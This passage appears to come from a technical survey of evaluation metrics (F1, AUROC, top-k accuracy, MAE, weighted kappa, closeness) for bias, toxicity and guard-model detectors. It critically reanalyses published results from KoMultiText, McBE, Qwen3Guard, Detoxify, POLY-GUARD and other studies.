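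The exponent has a much milder effect on AUROCs than on F1 scores, because AUROCs are usually closer together. Values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80 have an ordinary mean of 0.90 and a power mean of 0.88, a difference of only two points even though one group is clearly weaker. The exponent −5 is a convention, and another exponent could change the ranking.

The power mean has two further problems when applied to F1 scores. A single F1 of 0 makes the result 0, however good the other categories are, and a program that follows the formula literally will try to divide by zero. The result also depends on the number of categories. If the detector had eight labels with an F1 of 0.95 besides appearance bias, the power mean would be 0.41 rather than 0.33, although the detector would be no better at finding appearance bias, which it nearly always misses.

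## Scoring ordered labels: top-k accuracy and mean absolute error

F1 counts every wrong answer as equally wrong. That suits bias types, which have no order, but not ordered ratings such as KoMultiText's preference labels, which run from 0 (hate) to 4 (love). Plain accuracy has the same fault, and *Evaluation Methods for Ordinal Classification* (2009) points out that many researchers report nothing else for ordered classes. Choi and colleagues add top-2 accuracy and mean absolute error (MAE) to take account of the order, but only MAE does so.

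### The two definitions

Suppose a test set has $N$ texts, text $i$ has the true class $y_i$ (from 0 to 4), and the detector gives each class a score. Top-k accuracy is the share of texts whose true class is among the $k$ classes with the highest scores:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \in T_k(i)\,\right]$$

Here $T_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring classes for text $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When $k = 1$, top-$k$ accuracy is ordinary accuracy. If a detector's best guess for a comment is 3, its second guess is 4, and the true rating is 4, the prediction is a miss under ordinary accuracy but a hit under top-2 accuracy.

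Top-k accuracy is for tasks in which each text has exactly one class. Multi-label tasks have a similarly named score, precision at k, which is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring labels that apply. If a reply shows gender bias and appearance bias, and the detector's top three labels are gender, age and appearance, its precision at 3 is 2/3. When each text has one true class, precision at 2 is half of top-2 accuracy, so it can't exceed 0.5, while top-2 accuracy can reach 1.

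MAE looks only at the detector's final answer, $\hat y_i$, and averages its distance from the true class:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\hat y_i - y_i\right|$$

On a five-step scale it runs from 0 (always right) to 4.

### A program that always gives the same answer

Suppose 1,000 comments have the ratings 0 to 4 in shares of 25, 45, 24, 4 and 2%. A useless program answers 1 every time. Its accuracy is 45%, and its MAE is

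$$0.25\times 1+0.45\times 0+0.24\times 1+0.04\times 2+0.02\times 3 = 0.63$$

If the program always gives 0 and 1 as its two best guesses, its top-2 accuracy is 70%. Its macro F1 is only 0.12, because its F1 is zero for four of the five classes.

Now compare it with a detector that reads the comments and answers as follows:

| True rating | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
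| 0 (250 comments) | 120 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 (450) | 110 | 220 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 (240) | 30 | 70 | 110 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 (40) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 (20) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

This detector finds half of the comments rated 3 and 12 of the 20 rated 4, while the useless program finds none of them. Yet the detector's MAE is 0.65, slightly worse than the program's 0.63.

Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani (2009), in *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, proposed a simple remedy. They calculate the MAE separately for the texts of each true class and then average over the classes:

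$$\text{MAE}_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=0}^{4}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\left|\hat y_i-c\right|$$

where $N_c$ is the number of texts in class $c$. The useless program now scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 5, or 1.4, and the real detector scores 0.63. On a test set with equal numbers in every class, the two versions of MAE are identical.

On any five-step scale, the constant answer with the lowest class-averaged MAE is the middle class, which scores 1.2 regardless of how common each class is. A published class-averaged MAE on such a scale can therefore be compared with 1.2. The baseline for ordinary MAE depends on the data, and the best constant answer is not always the most common class. In Baccianella and colleagues' test set of hotel reviews, 45% had five stars and 34.5% had four. Always answering "four" gives a lower MAE on this set than always answering "five", because four is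 closer to every review with three stars or fewer.

In their results, the choice of average greatly affects how a trained model compares with a constant answer. For guests' overall ratings, the model had an MAE of 0.621, barely better than the 0.631 of the best constant answer, but the figures were 0.788 and 1.200 when averaged over classes. For ratings of value for money, the model was worse than a constant answer by ordinary MAE (0.847 against 0.756) but better by the class average (1.085 against 1.200).

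Sakai (2021), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification*, reports results from a research contest on rating how favourable tweets are towards a topic. A baseline that always answered "neutral" ranked first of 12 entries by ordinary MAE but tenth by class-averaged MAE. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

Class averaging makes the score depend heavily on a few texts. In the example, five more one-step mistakes would raise the class average by 0.05 if they were among the 20 comments rated 4, but by only 0.002 if they were among the 450 comments rated 1.

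### The average size of a mistake

Accuracy and MAE together reveal something that neither shows alone. A correct answer adds nothing to the sum of distances, and a wrong one adds at least 1. The sum is therefore at least as large as the number of wrong answers, $W$, and dividing both by $N$ gives

$$\text{MAE} \ge \frac{W}{N} = 1-\text{accuracy}$$

The two sides are equal only if every mistake is a single step. Dividing the sum of distances by the number of mistakes, rather than the number of texts, gives the average size of a mistake:

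$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat y_i-y_i\right| = \frac{\text{MAE}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

Readers can use the inequality to check whether a paper's reported accuracy and MAE are consistent. For example, an accuracy of 70% with an MAE of 0.25 is impossible unless the detector can give fractional scores such as 2.4.

The average size of a detector's mistakes describes the kind of mistakes it makes but doesn't measure how good it is. The useless program's mistakes average 1.15 steps (a mean absolute error of 0.63 divided by an error rate of 0.55), while the real detector's average 1.25. The program does better because it always gives the same answer, and 94% of the comments are within one step of that answer. Its within-one accuracy, the share of answers at most one step from the truth, is therefore also higher, at 94% compared with the detector's 88%.

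### What top-k accuracy leaves out

A top-2 accuracy of 70% should be compared with the 40% that two random guesses out of five would score. Four random guesses would score 80%. On skewed data, the better baseline is the combined share of the two most common classes. Here that share is 70%, so a program that always guesses those two classes would do just as well.

Top-2 accuracy doesn't require the two guesses to be neighbours on the scale. A detector that gives a comment 0.48 for hate and 0.47 for love plainly can't distinguish hate from love in it, but top-2 accuracy counts the prediction as correct whichever of the two labels is true. Renumbering the five classes at random would leave every top-2 score unchanged, so the metric can't reflect their order.

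A deployed system also has to act on one answer. A filter for hateful comments must either hide a comment or show it, even if its second guess was "neutral". Top-2 accuracy makes more sense when a person picks from a short list of suggestions. It can also help a developer diagnose errors, since a large gap between accuracy and top-2 accuracy means that the right class was often the model's second guess.

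### What MAE assumes

MAE counts one four-step mistake the same as four one-step mistakes. Suppose one detector makes 200 one-step mistakes in 1,000 comments, and another makes 50 four-step mistakes, labeling love as hate or hate as love. Both have an MAE of 0.20, though many people would prefer the first.

Squaring each distance before averaging gives the mean squared error, which is 0.20 for the first detector and 0.80 for the second. Baccianella and colleagues mention an argument for squaring for product reviews. Different reviewers may give the same text neighbouring ratings, so a one-step difference may hardly be a mistake. But squaring also assumes something, that a four-step mistake is as bad as sixteen one-step ones.

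MAE also treats all steps between adjacent labels as equal in size. If one detector rates 100 of 1,000 comments 1 when they should be 0, and makes no other errors, its MAE is 0.10. If another rates 120 of them 2 when they should be 3, its MAE is 0.12, so the first detector scores better. But if the step from 0 to 1 is twice as large as the step from 2 to 3, and the smaller step counts as 1, the first detector's average error is 0.20 and the second's is still 0.12. The labels don't show how large the steps are, because annotators only put the comments in order.

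### Weighted kappa, rank correlation and closeness

Weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement between annotators, by giving each pair of classes a penalty $w_{ij}$:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of texts with answer $i$ and true class $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the number expected if answers and true classes were unrelated. The linear version uses $w_{ij} = |i-j|$, and the quadratic version uses $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$. The real detector has a linear kappa of 0.37 and a quadratic kappa of 0.50, so a paper that reports "weighted kappa" needs to name the weights.

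A program that always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0, because its answers are unrelated to the truth and the two sums are equal. This makes the useless program easy to spot. But Sakai points out that kappa can't distinguish between constant answers, even though always answering "neutral" is usually less wrong than always answering "hate". Kappa also depends on the spread of the ratings. The same mistakes give a higher kappa on a test set with more extreme comments, because chance agreement is lower there.

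Rank correlation, such as Kendall's or Spearman's, makes no assumption about the size of the steps between labels. It measures only whether texts with higher true ratings get higher predicted ratings. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues, 2020) shows that a system can therefore rank every item correctly and still get every rating wrong, for example by rating three items very high, high and low when the true ratings are high, low and very low. Rank correlation suits an operator who wants moderators to see the worst comments first, but not one who acts on the ratings.

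Amigó and colleagues wanted a metric with three properties. Its value should not depend on the numbers assigned to the classes, it should improve whenever an answer moves closer to the truth, and a mistake in a small class should count for more than one in a large class. MAE lacks the first and third, weighted kappa lacks the first, and rank correlation lacks the second.

Their own metric, the closeness evaluation measure, has all three as long as every class has examples. Two classes are close if few texts lie between them. For an answer $i$ and a true class $j$ above it, the closeness is

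$$\text{prox}(i,j) = -\log_2\frac{\frac{n_i}{2}+\sum_{k=i+1}^{j} n_k}{N}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of texts whose true class is $k$. (When $j$ is below $i$, the sum runs over the classes from $j$ up to $i-1$.) The final score is the total closeness of the detector's answers divided by the total for perfect answers.

In the example, rating a true 4 as 3 earns −log₂(40/1,000), or 4.64, because very few comments have either rating. Rating it as 1 earns 0.93, and rating it correctly earns 6.64. Correctly rating a true 1 earns only 2.15, less than rating a true 4 as 3.

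| | Always answers 1 | Real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45% | 48% |
| MAE | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Class-averaged MAE | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Macro F1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.50 |
| Closeness measure | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The closeness measure assumes that the distance between two classes depends on how often people use them. Amigó and colleagues illustrate this with reviews of academic papers. "Weak accept" and "weak reject" have a closeness of 0.23 when nearly all reviewers choose one of the middle ratings, but 4.38 when most reviewers take a firm stance. The assumption is reasonable for reviewers with different habits, but it seems less so for a severity scale, because a threat of violence doesn't become more like an insult when both are rare.

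In Amigó and colleagues' tests, their closeness measure was the best or nearly the best at reflecting three other metrics at once (accuracy, Kendall's correlation and a measure of shared information). Sakai objects that choosing a different three could change this result. He also repeatedly split the data from two tweet contests in half and checked whether each metric ranked the entries the same way on both halves. Averaged over the contests, the closeness measure and accuracy were the least consistent, which contradicts Amigó and colleagues' finding that their measure was among the most stable. Sakai recommends linear weighted kappa, together with the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which can tell constant answers apart.

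A paper that uses a five-step scale should ideally include the full table of predicted ratings against true ratings. The table has only 25 numbers, and a reader who prefers another metric can calculate it from them.

### Rating bias from 0 to 10

Lan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *McBE*, use MAE to grade language models themselves. Their benchmark has 4,077 Chinese test items in 12 categories of bias, and in one of its five tasks a model rates how biased a sentence is, from 0 to 10. One sentence suggests that a man did not work hard as a graduate student because his first university was only average. Its human score is 5. Each human score is the mean of six annotators' ratings, and if the highest and lowest differed by more than 3.5, the annotators discussed the sentence and scored it again. The model's result is

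$$100-10\times\text{MAE}$$

This formula gives high scores to poor ratings. A program that answers 5 for every sentence is never more than 5 points off, so it scores at least 50 out of 100. On a sentence with a human rating of 5, random whole numbers from 0 to 10 are off by 2.7 on average, which gives a score of 73. A result in the seventies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a constant answer scores on the same sentences.

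This rating task measures whether a model recognises bias as people do, although Lan and colleagues describe higher scores as showing less bias. A model could rate prejudice accurately and still write prejudiced text. Their results suggest that models can get better at recognising bias while getting worse at avoiding it. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, their scores on the rating task generally rose. Their scores fell from 87.69 to 77.11 on another task, which tests whether a model finds some versions of a sentence more likely than others, such as versions about different groups. Lan and colleagues think the small models did well on that task largely because they chose at random.

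### Severity levels in safety models

Some detectors that screen chatbots also use severity scales. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines levels from 0 (safe) to 4 for 11 topics, including profanity and hate. Harm to a whole group, for example, counts as more severe than harm to one person. Annotators' agreement was 0.53 by Fleiss' kappa, which ignores the order of the levels, and 0.67 by ordinal alpha. The difference suggests that many disagreements were small.

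Yin and colleagues nevertheless score their detector's severity ratings by F1, which treats a level 4 reply rated 3 the same as one rated 1. Their detector is right more often than GPT-4o with five examples, with a macro F1 of 78.4 against 54.3. F1 doesn't measure how far off the wrong answers are, though, and reporting an MAE as well would have taken no extra work.

They also give a good reason to have severity labels, which is that a detector's probabilities can be a poor guide to severity. Llama Guard 3's average probability for "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every level of harm. Even their own detector's probabilities put replies to the same request in the wrong order of severity for 80 of 279 requests.

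*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller set of scores for a detector that judges images, requests about them and replies. Its accuracy on five levels is 71.5% and its MAE is 0.33, so its wrong answers are off by an average of 1.14 steps. The useless program's average was about the same, at 1.15, but the detector's result means more because most of its test set has equal numbers at each level. Always choosing the middle level of such a set would give an accuracy of 20%, with wrong answers off by an average of 1.5 steps.

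Wang and colleagues set the levels for requests and replies in this test set by combining the verdicts of three existing detectors, not by asking people to judge severity. The levels run from unanimously safe through disputed to unanimously unsafe, so a mild insult that all three detectors flagged would get the highest level. When five people rated 600 items directly, the new detector matched their most common answer on 59.8% and had an MAE of 0.51. The labels it had learned from did worse, at 52.5% and 0.66. The detector's quadratic kappa of 0.81 looks much better than 59.8%, mainly because squared weights penalize one-step mistakes only lightly.

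Other evaluations reduce the levels to a yes or no. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a detector with a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To create that label, the team trained one set of models on extra safe examples and another on extra unsafe ones, then applied it to texts on which the two sets disagreed. For scoring, "controversial" counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The largest version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on one set of user requests, but 91.4 and 76.0 on another.

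Its published average over seven such sets, 90.0, uses the score from whichever mode did better on each set. With one mode throughout, the average would be 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. An operator may well know which mode fits a given policy, but choosing the mode by the test results inflates the detector's score.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the line between safe and unsafe moves. Annotators sorted 4,000 texts into five levels of severity, and the researchers drew the line after the first level (strict), the second (moderate) or the third (loose). Even with a threshold tuned for each line, Qwen3Guard's F1 on users' requests was 19.2% lower under the loose line than under the strict one.

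Part of that drop occurs because only a quarter of the texts are unsafe under the loose line, compared with half under the strict one. F1 falls when a category gets rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. If a detector caught 90% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones under both lines, its F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.82, a drop of 9%.

MAE is also the sum of four error rates, one for each place a line can be drawn on a five-step scale, because the size of a mistake is the number of lines between the answer and the truth. For the useless program these rates are 25%, 30%, 6% and 2%, which add up to 0.63. For the real detector they are 27.0%, 27.4%, 8.6% and 1.9%. An operator who has settled on a line needs only that line's error rate, split into misses and false alarms.

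## Published results, category by category

KoMultiText, a 2023 Korean dataset, covers profanity, bias and preference, so one set of results shows how the different scores behave. Choi and colleagues presented it at a workshop on language models. People wrote the comments in the dataset, so the results measure how well detectors moderate a forum rather than how well they judge a chatbot's output.

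### The comments and the encoders

Choi and colleagues took the comments in the order they appeared on a popular section of the South Korean forum DC Inside. The four annotators discussed confusing comments as a group, and a moderator decided the cases they still disagreed on.

Choi and colleagues put 38,361 labelled comments in the training set and 2,000 in the test set. The training set is skewed, with few comments rated "like" or "love" and between 1,205 and 4,217 examples of each type of bias. They chose the test comments to make the classes as even as possible, and the annotators went over the test labels again together.

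They then fine-tuned four encoders pretrained on Korean: KR-BERT, KoBigBird, KoELECTRA and a Korean version of RoBERTa. In the single-task setting, they trained a separate copy of the encoder for each of preference, profanity and bias, though the bias model still handles nine types at once. In the joint setting, they trained one encoder on all three tasks, with about a third as many parameters in total. In both settings, they gave rare classes extra weight in the loss. The paper has no unweighted version for comparison, so readers can't tell whether the weights helped.

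### Preference ratings

| Encoder | Accuracy, joint | Accuracy, single | Top-2 accuracy, single | MAE, single | Average size of a mistake, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoBigBird | 69.80% | 78.47% | 93.81% | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| KoELECTRA | 65.35% | 76.24% | 93.56% | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| RoBERTa | 70.54% | 75.74% | 92.57% | 0.33 | 1.36 |
| KR-BERT | 72.28% | 74.01% | 94.55% | 0.27 | 1.04 |

The last column is the MAE divided by the error rate. Among the single-task models, KoBigBird has the best accuracy and the best MAE. KR-BERT has the lowest accuracy but the best top-2 accuracy and the smallest average mistake, at 1.04 steps. RoBERTa is right slightly more often than KR-BERT, but its mistakes are larger on average.

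These percentages seem to come from 404 comments, perhaps part of the 2,000-comment test set or an earlier version of it. They can't come from all 2,000, because every accuracy would then be a multiple of 0.05%, and 78.47% is not. All sixteen accuracies and top-2 accuracies in the paper's main table match whole numbers of comments out of 404, to within 0.01 of a percentage point.

If so, KR-BERT got 105 ratings wrong and RoBERTa 98. KR-BERT's errors add up to about 109 steps, so at least 94% of them were off by only one step. RoBERTa's add up to about 133 steps, so between 12 and 37 of them were off by more than one step. KR-BERT's second guess was correct for 83 of its 105 errors, compared with 62 of 87 for KoBigBird.

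There are too few comments to rank the four encoders reliably. KoBigBird rates only nine more comments correctly than KoELECTRA, and the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 74% to 82%. All four are clearly better than always choosing the middle rating, which gives an accuracy of 20% and an MAE of 1.2 when the classes are equal in size.

Joint training reduced the accuracy of every encoder, by 1.7 points for KR-BERT and 10.9 for KoELECTRA. KR-BERT went from last place among the single-task models to first among the joint ones.

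### Profanity and nine types of bias

The joint KR-BERT model has an F1 of 95.84 and an AUROC of 98.43 for profanity. Choi and colleagues attribute this to consistent wording, which is plausible, since one swear word alone occurs 4,143 times in the profane training comments. They also say that the models recognise new slang, typos and context. The paper doesn't compare the models with a word list, a test that could have shown how much the encoders add.

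The same model's results for bias are much less even:

| Type of bias | Training examples | Test examples | F1 | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 2,492 | 200 | 85.71 | 98.13 | 91.96 |
| Generation | 1,313 | 187 | 85.39 | 98.03 | 92.03 |
| Nation | 1,697 | 175 | 82.35 | 97.36 | 88.68 |
| Gender | 3,315 | 198 | 77.36 | 93.27 | 79.50 |
| Race | 1,881 | 173 | 77.14 | 98.81 | 77.56 |
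| Region | 1,610 | 181 | 76.19 | 92.05 | 79.39 |
| Appearance | 1,205 | 203 | 73.47 | 93.89 | 74.73 |
| Social hierarchy | 1,333 | 179 | 68.66 | 91.93 | 73.27 |
| Others | 4,217 | 178 | 49.46 | 85.56 | 46.89 |

The mean AUROC is 94.34, and leaving out "others" would raise it by only about one point. The AUROC for "others" looks respectable at 85.56, but the F1 is only 49.46, which is the fraction 46/93. If the 404 comments had the same mix as the full test set, about 36 of them belonged to "others". The model would then have found 23 of these, missed 13 and raised 34 false alarms, so most of its flags for this category would be wrong.

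Race has the highest AUROC of the nine types but only the sixth-highest area under the precision-recall curve. The model ranks racially biased comments above nearly all others, but its false alarms must be near the top of the ranking.

Some low F1 scores may be due to poorly chosen thresholds. For race, the single-task KoELECTRA has a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the joint KR-BERT (81.29 against 77.56) but a lower F1 (65.12 against 77.14). It ranks the comments at least as well but uses a worse threshold, which a developer could probably fix without retraining.

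### Why "others" is so hard

All four encoders score lowest on "others" in both settings, although it has the most training examples. Across the nine categories, the rank correlation between the number of training examples and the joint KR-BERT's F1 is only 0.02. Without "others" it is 0.45, but eight categories are too few to support a firm conclusion. Generation and social hierarchy have nearly the same number of examples, but their F1 scores differ by 17 points.

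Choi and colleagues give two reasons for the weakness. The category mixes many kinds of prejudice, including prejudice about religion, occupation, animals and particular communities, and some of these have too few examples. The word counts in the paper fit the first reason, because "others" has no single word from which a classifier can learn a lot. Its most common word, "money", occurs 224 times in 4,217 comments, whereas an insult for old people derived from the word for dentures occurs 558 times in the 1,313 comments with generational bias.

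Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the scores either. The name of the Jeolla region occurs 748 times in the 1,610 comments with regional bias, an even higher rate, but F1 for region is only 76.19. This may be partly because people also mention Jeolla without prejudice.

The category descriptions also overlap. "Social hierarchy" and "others", the two weakest categories, both include prejudice about someone's job, so an insult to delivery riders could belong to either. A slur for Chinese people is among the eight most common words for nation, race, politics and "others", so a classifier can't choose among those four labels from that word alone.

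The paper suggests that more data would help. It might, but the "others" category would still combine several kinds of bias. Dividing it into religion, occupation and so on would at least show which kinds the detector handles badly.

### Claims to treat with caution

Choi and colleagues say that their approach "surpasses human-level accuracy", but their paper contains no human score to compare it with. To get one, they would need to have people who did not set the labels classify the test comments, and then score those people's answers against the same labels. The paper also doesn't report how often the four annotators agreed before their discussions, which would have given a rough idea of human accuracy.

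The learning curves in the paper come from the test set, and the text picks out their peaks over 30 rounds of training. For the joint KR-BERT model, several of these peaks are the same figures that appear in the main results, including the accuracy of 72.28%, the top-2 accuracy of 93.56% and the MAE of 0.32. Choosing the best round on the test set inflates a score. If accuracy varied randomly by about one point from round to round after levelling off, the best of 25 rounds would be about two points above a typical one. The peaks may also come from different rounds, in which case no single version of the model achieved all of them. (The average sizes of mistakes calculated above would be slightly off for the same reason.)

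Some figures in the text differ from those in the tables. The text gives 95.75 as the best F1 for profanity among single-task models, but the table has 96.33. According to the text, the joint KR-BERT's highest precision-recall area for any type of bias is 95.02, for region. The table has 79.39 for region, and its highest value is for generation.

In the table of results by type of bias, the single-task rows for KoBigBird and KR-BERT are identical in 26 of 27 cells, which is very unlikely for two different encoders. The averages of both rows match KoBigBird's scores in the main table, not KR-BERT's, so the KR-BERT row is probably a copying error. If so, the paper does not report single-task KR-BERT's results by type of bias, and readers cannot check whether joint training helped KR-BERT with some types and hurt it with others.

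For rare types of bias, a test set with the forum's natural proportions would probably have given lower scores than the rebalanced one, although Choi and colleagues expected that it might give higher scores. Appearance bias is in about 10% of the test comments but only 3% of the training comments. If a detector found 85% of it and wrongly flagged 5% of the other comments, its precision on the test set would be 66% and its F1 0.74, close to the published figure. At the 3% rate, its precision would be 36% and its F1 0.50.

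### Twelve English datasets

In a broader 2025 study, Majumdar and colleagues combined twelve datasets, for a total of 46,781 English texts, and set aside 47% of these for testing. They removed texts that were very similar to a training example. Then they compared fine-tuned models with larger ones that were given only a prompt, with or without examples.

Judging by the published error rates, about 74% of the test texts are biased, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.85 for telling biased from unbiased texts. None of the five prompted models reached that without examples. With ten examples each, the best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, got to 0.89, but it wrongly flagged 56% of the unbiased texts. The best fine-tuned encoder had an F1 of 0.94 and wrongly flagged 23%. (The prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.)

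The averages combine results on very easy and fairly hard texts. DeBERTa-v2-XL, the encoder with the best overall F1, got every label right for all the test texts from BEC-Pro and WinoQueer, whose sentences follow templates. It got every label right for 72% of the social media posts from HateXplain and 75% of those from SBIC.

Nationality was consistently the weakest category for the fine-tuned models. Socioeconomic status was the strongest, though it is one of the less common categories, so here too the number of examples doesn't explain the ranking. Majumdar and colleagues do not explain why status is so easy to detect. It may depend on which datasets the examples came from, since a category with many template sentences would be easier to learn. Nationality may score low partly because its border with race is unclear.

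To measure unevenness, they took the share of biased texts that a model missed for each kind of group and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. They also tested whether models missed more when a text targeted two kinds of group at once, such as women and Black people in the same joke. They ran each fine-tuned model with the ordinary loss and with a loss that gives rare categories more weight:

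| Model | Gap between kinds of group, ordinary loss | Same gap, weighted loss | Gap for gender plus race, ordinary loss | Same gap, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.490 | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.251 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.307 | 0.192 | 0.548 | 0.373 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 0.312 | 0.208 | 0.564 | 0.305 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.602 | 0.299 |

RoBERTa-base trained with the ordinary loss had a miss rate 49 percentage points higher for one kind of group than for another. Weighting reduced this gap for all six fine-tuned models. It also reduced nearly all the gaps for texts with two targets, but those gaps remained large. RoBERTa-large still had a 37-point gap for texts targeting both gender and race.

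Part of the gap for double targets may come from the scoring. If a text counts as found only when the model names both targets, a model that finds each target 90% of the time, independently, will find both 81% of the time. That 9-point drop is too small to account for a gap of 37 points.

Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples had a gap of only 0.088 for gender plus race, but it also flagged more than half of the unbiased texts. A program that flags everything for every group has no gaps in its miss rates, so judging fairness from a small gap also requires the false alarm rate.

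The weighting experiment is the most direct test in these studies of whether imbalance causes weak categories, and the result suggests that it is one cause. F1 for nationality improved in every model. However, the weighted models trained for six rounds and the unweighted ones for four, so the longer training may have contributed to the improvement. False alarms also increased for all six weighted models, and DeBERTa-v3-large's macro F1 fell from 81.7 to 77.6.

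Majumdar and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama Guard 3. With ten examples, its F1 was 90 on HateXplain and 92 on WinoQueer but zero on BEC-Pro, which covers stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. A detector made for harmful content evidently misses this sort of bias. But the benchmark's definition is very broad. Its instructions list a woman cooking as an example of a gender-role stereotype, and many people would not flag such a sentence.

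### Detoxify's average and its F1

Detoxify is a free, widely used set of toxicity classifiers. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied the original version, a BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments to predict six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. Its mean AUROC over the six labels is 98.6%. For toxicity alone, macro F1 is 0.815 and weighted F1 is 0.926, both averaged over the toxic and non-toxic classes.

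These two figures are enough to estimate F1 for the toxic comments, which is the score an operator needs. The F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic comments must add up to twice the macro average, or 1.63. Non-toxic comments are more common and easier to classify, so their score is the higher of the two. It must be between the weighted average, 0.926, and 1, which puts F1 for the toxic comments between 0.63 and 0.70.

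The 98.6% AUROC and the figure of roughly 0.67 aren't quite comparable, because the first covers six labels and the second only one. Still, an operator who saw only the AUROC would probably expect far fewer errors. The published figures also don't include an F1 for identity attacks, the label closest to social bias.

Some errors occur because a text names a group. Detoxify gave a toxicity score of 0.88 to a remark that praised a modern city where nobody judges you for being gay. A cheerful sentence that mentioned the city's many Black people got 0.53. Greco and colleagues listed the 400 words that contributed most to toxic classifications and had GPT-3.5 mark those that referred to a legally protected characteristic, such as race or religion. GPT-3.5 marked 93, while one human expert marked 72 and another marked 66.

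The researchers then deleted the 93 words from the training comments and trained a new model. Only 40 of its top 400 words referred to protected characteristics. Macro F1 rose from 0.815 to 0.828, mainly because of fewer false alarms, while the mean AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.981. A developer choosing by AUROC would have kept the original model, which relied more on group names.

This is good evidence that group names mislead the detector, since removing them changed its behaviour. It is less certain that removing them caused the small rise in F1. Greco and colleagues compared the new model with the published Detoxify, not with a copy retrained on the unaltered comments, so other differences in training could explain the gain of 0.013.

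### Guard models in different fields

Guard models, the detectors that screen a chatbot's requests and replies, are also uneven. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 of them on texts from eight fields. They collected more than 150 real policies, such as platforms' conduct rules and the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and extracted over 400 categories of risk. Language models with few safeguards wrote texts that broke the rules, along with harmless texts on the same topics. The table gives F1 for some of the guard models:

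| Guard model | Messaging | Human resources (service firms) | Education | GDPR | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 66.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 44.7 | 64.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 6.0 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

If half the texts are unsafe, as the paired design suggests, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 67. Many guard models score below that in most fields. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scores between 46 and 52 in every field, with a recall of 44% to 53%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

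Newer versions are not always better. Llama Guard 4 beats Llama Guard 2 on messaging but finds 3% of the GDPR violations, compared with 60% for the older model. Kang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which newer versions cover more kinds of risk but do worse on some common ones. The GDPR drop doesn't quite fit this, because privacy law is not a common topic for such detectors. A more likely reason is that Meta's built-in categories leave out most of what the law forbids, but the experiment doesn't test this.

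Kang and colleagues also find that performance varies widely between categories of risk. The human-resources texts include discriminatory hiring, and the education texts include biased teaching material. Both fields also contain privacy violations and other misconduct, so an F1 of 80 for human resources is not a score for detecting bias. None of the eight fields isolates profanity.

### Weaknesses that recur and reasons that don't

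No type of bias scores lowest in both studies. Nationality scores lowest for Majumdar and colleagues' fine-tuned models but third highest for the joint KR-BERT. Prejudice about status scores near the bottom in Korean but at the top in English. Appearance comes closest to being a shared weakness, with low scores and the fewest examples in both studies.

A small dataset of film dialogue is a useful further test of whether the number of examples matters. Singh, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset*, had two specialists label 35 film scripts and fine-tuned a language model, BART-large, to identify the type of bias:

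| Type of bias | Training examples | Annotators' agreement (kappa) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ | 11 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Race | 257 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Religion | 62 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Gender | 87 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Age | 49 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Occupation | 141 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The category with the fewest examples, 11, has the highest F1, and the one with the second-most examples has the lowest. However, the model had already trained on about 16,000 texts from other datasets, including comments that attack LGBTQ people, so it had learned from far more than 11 examples. The top score is also very uncertain, because a recall of 0.73 matches finding 8 of 11 examples, which gives a 95% interval of 43% to 90%.

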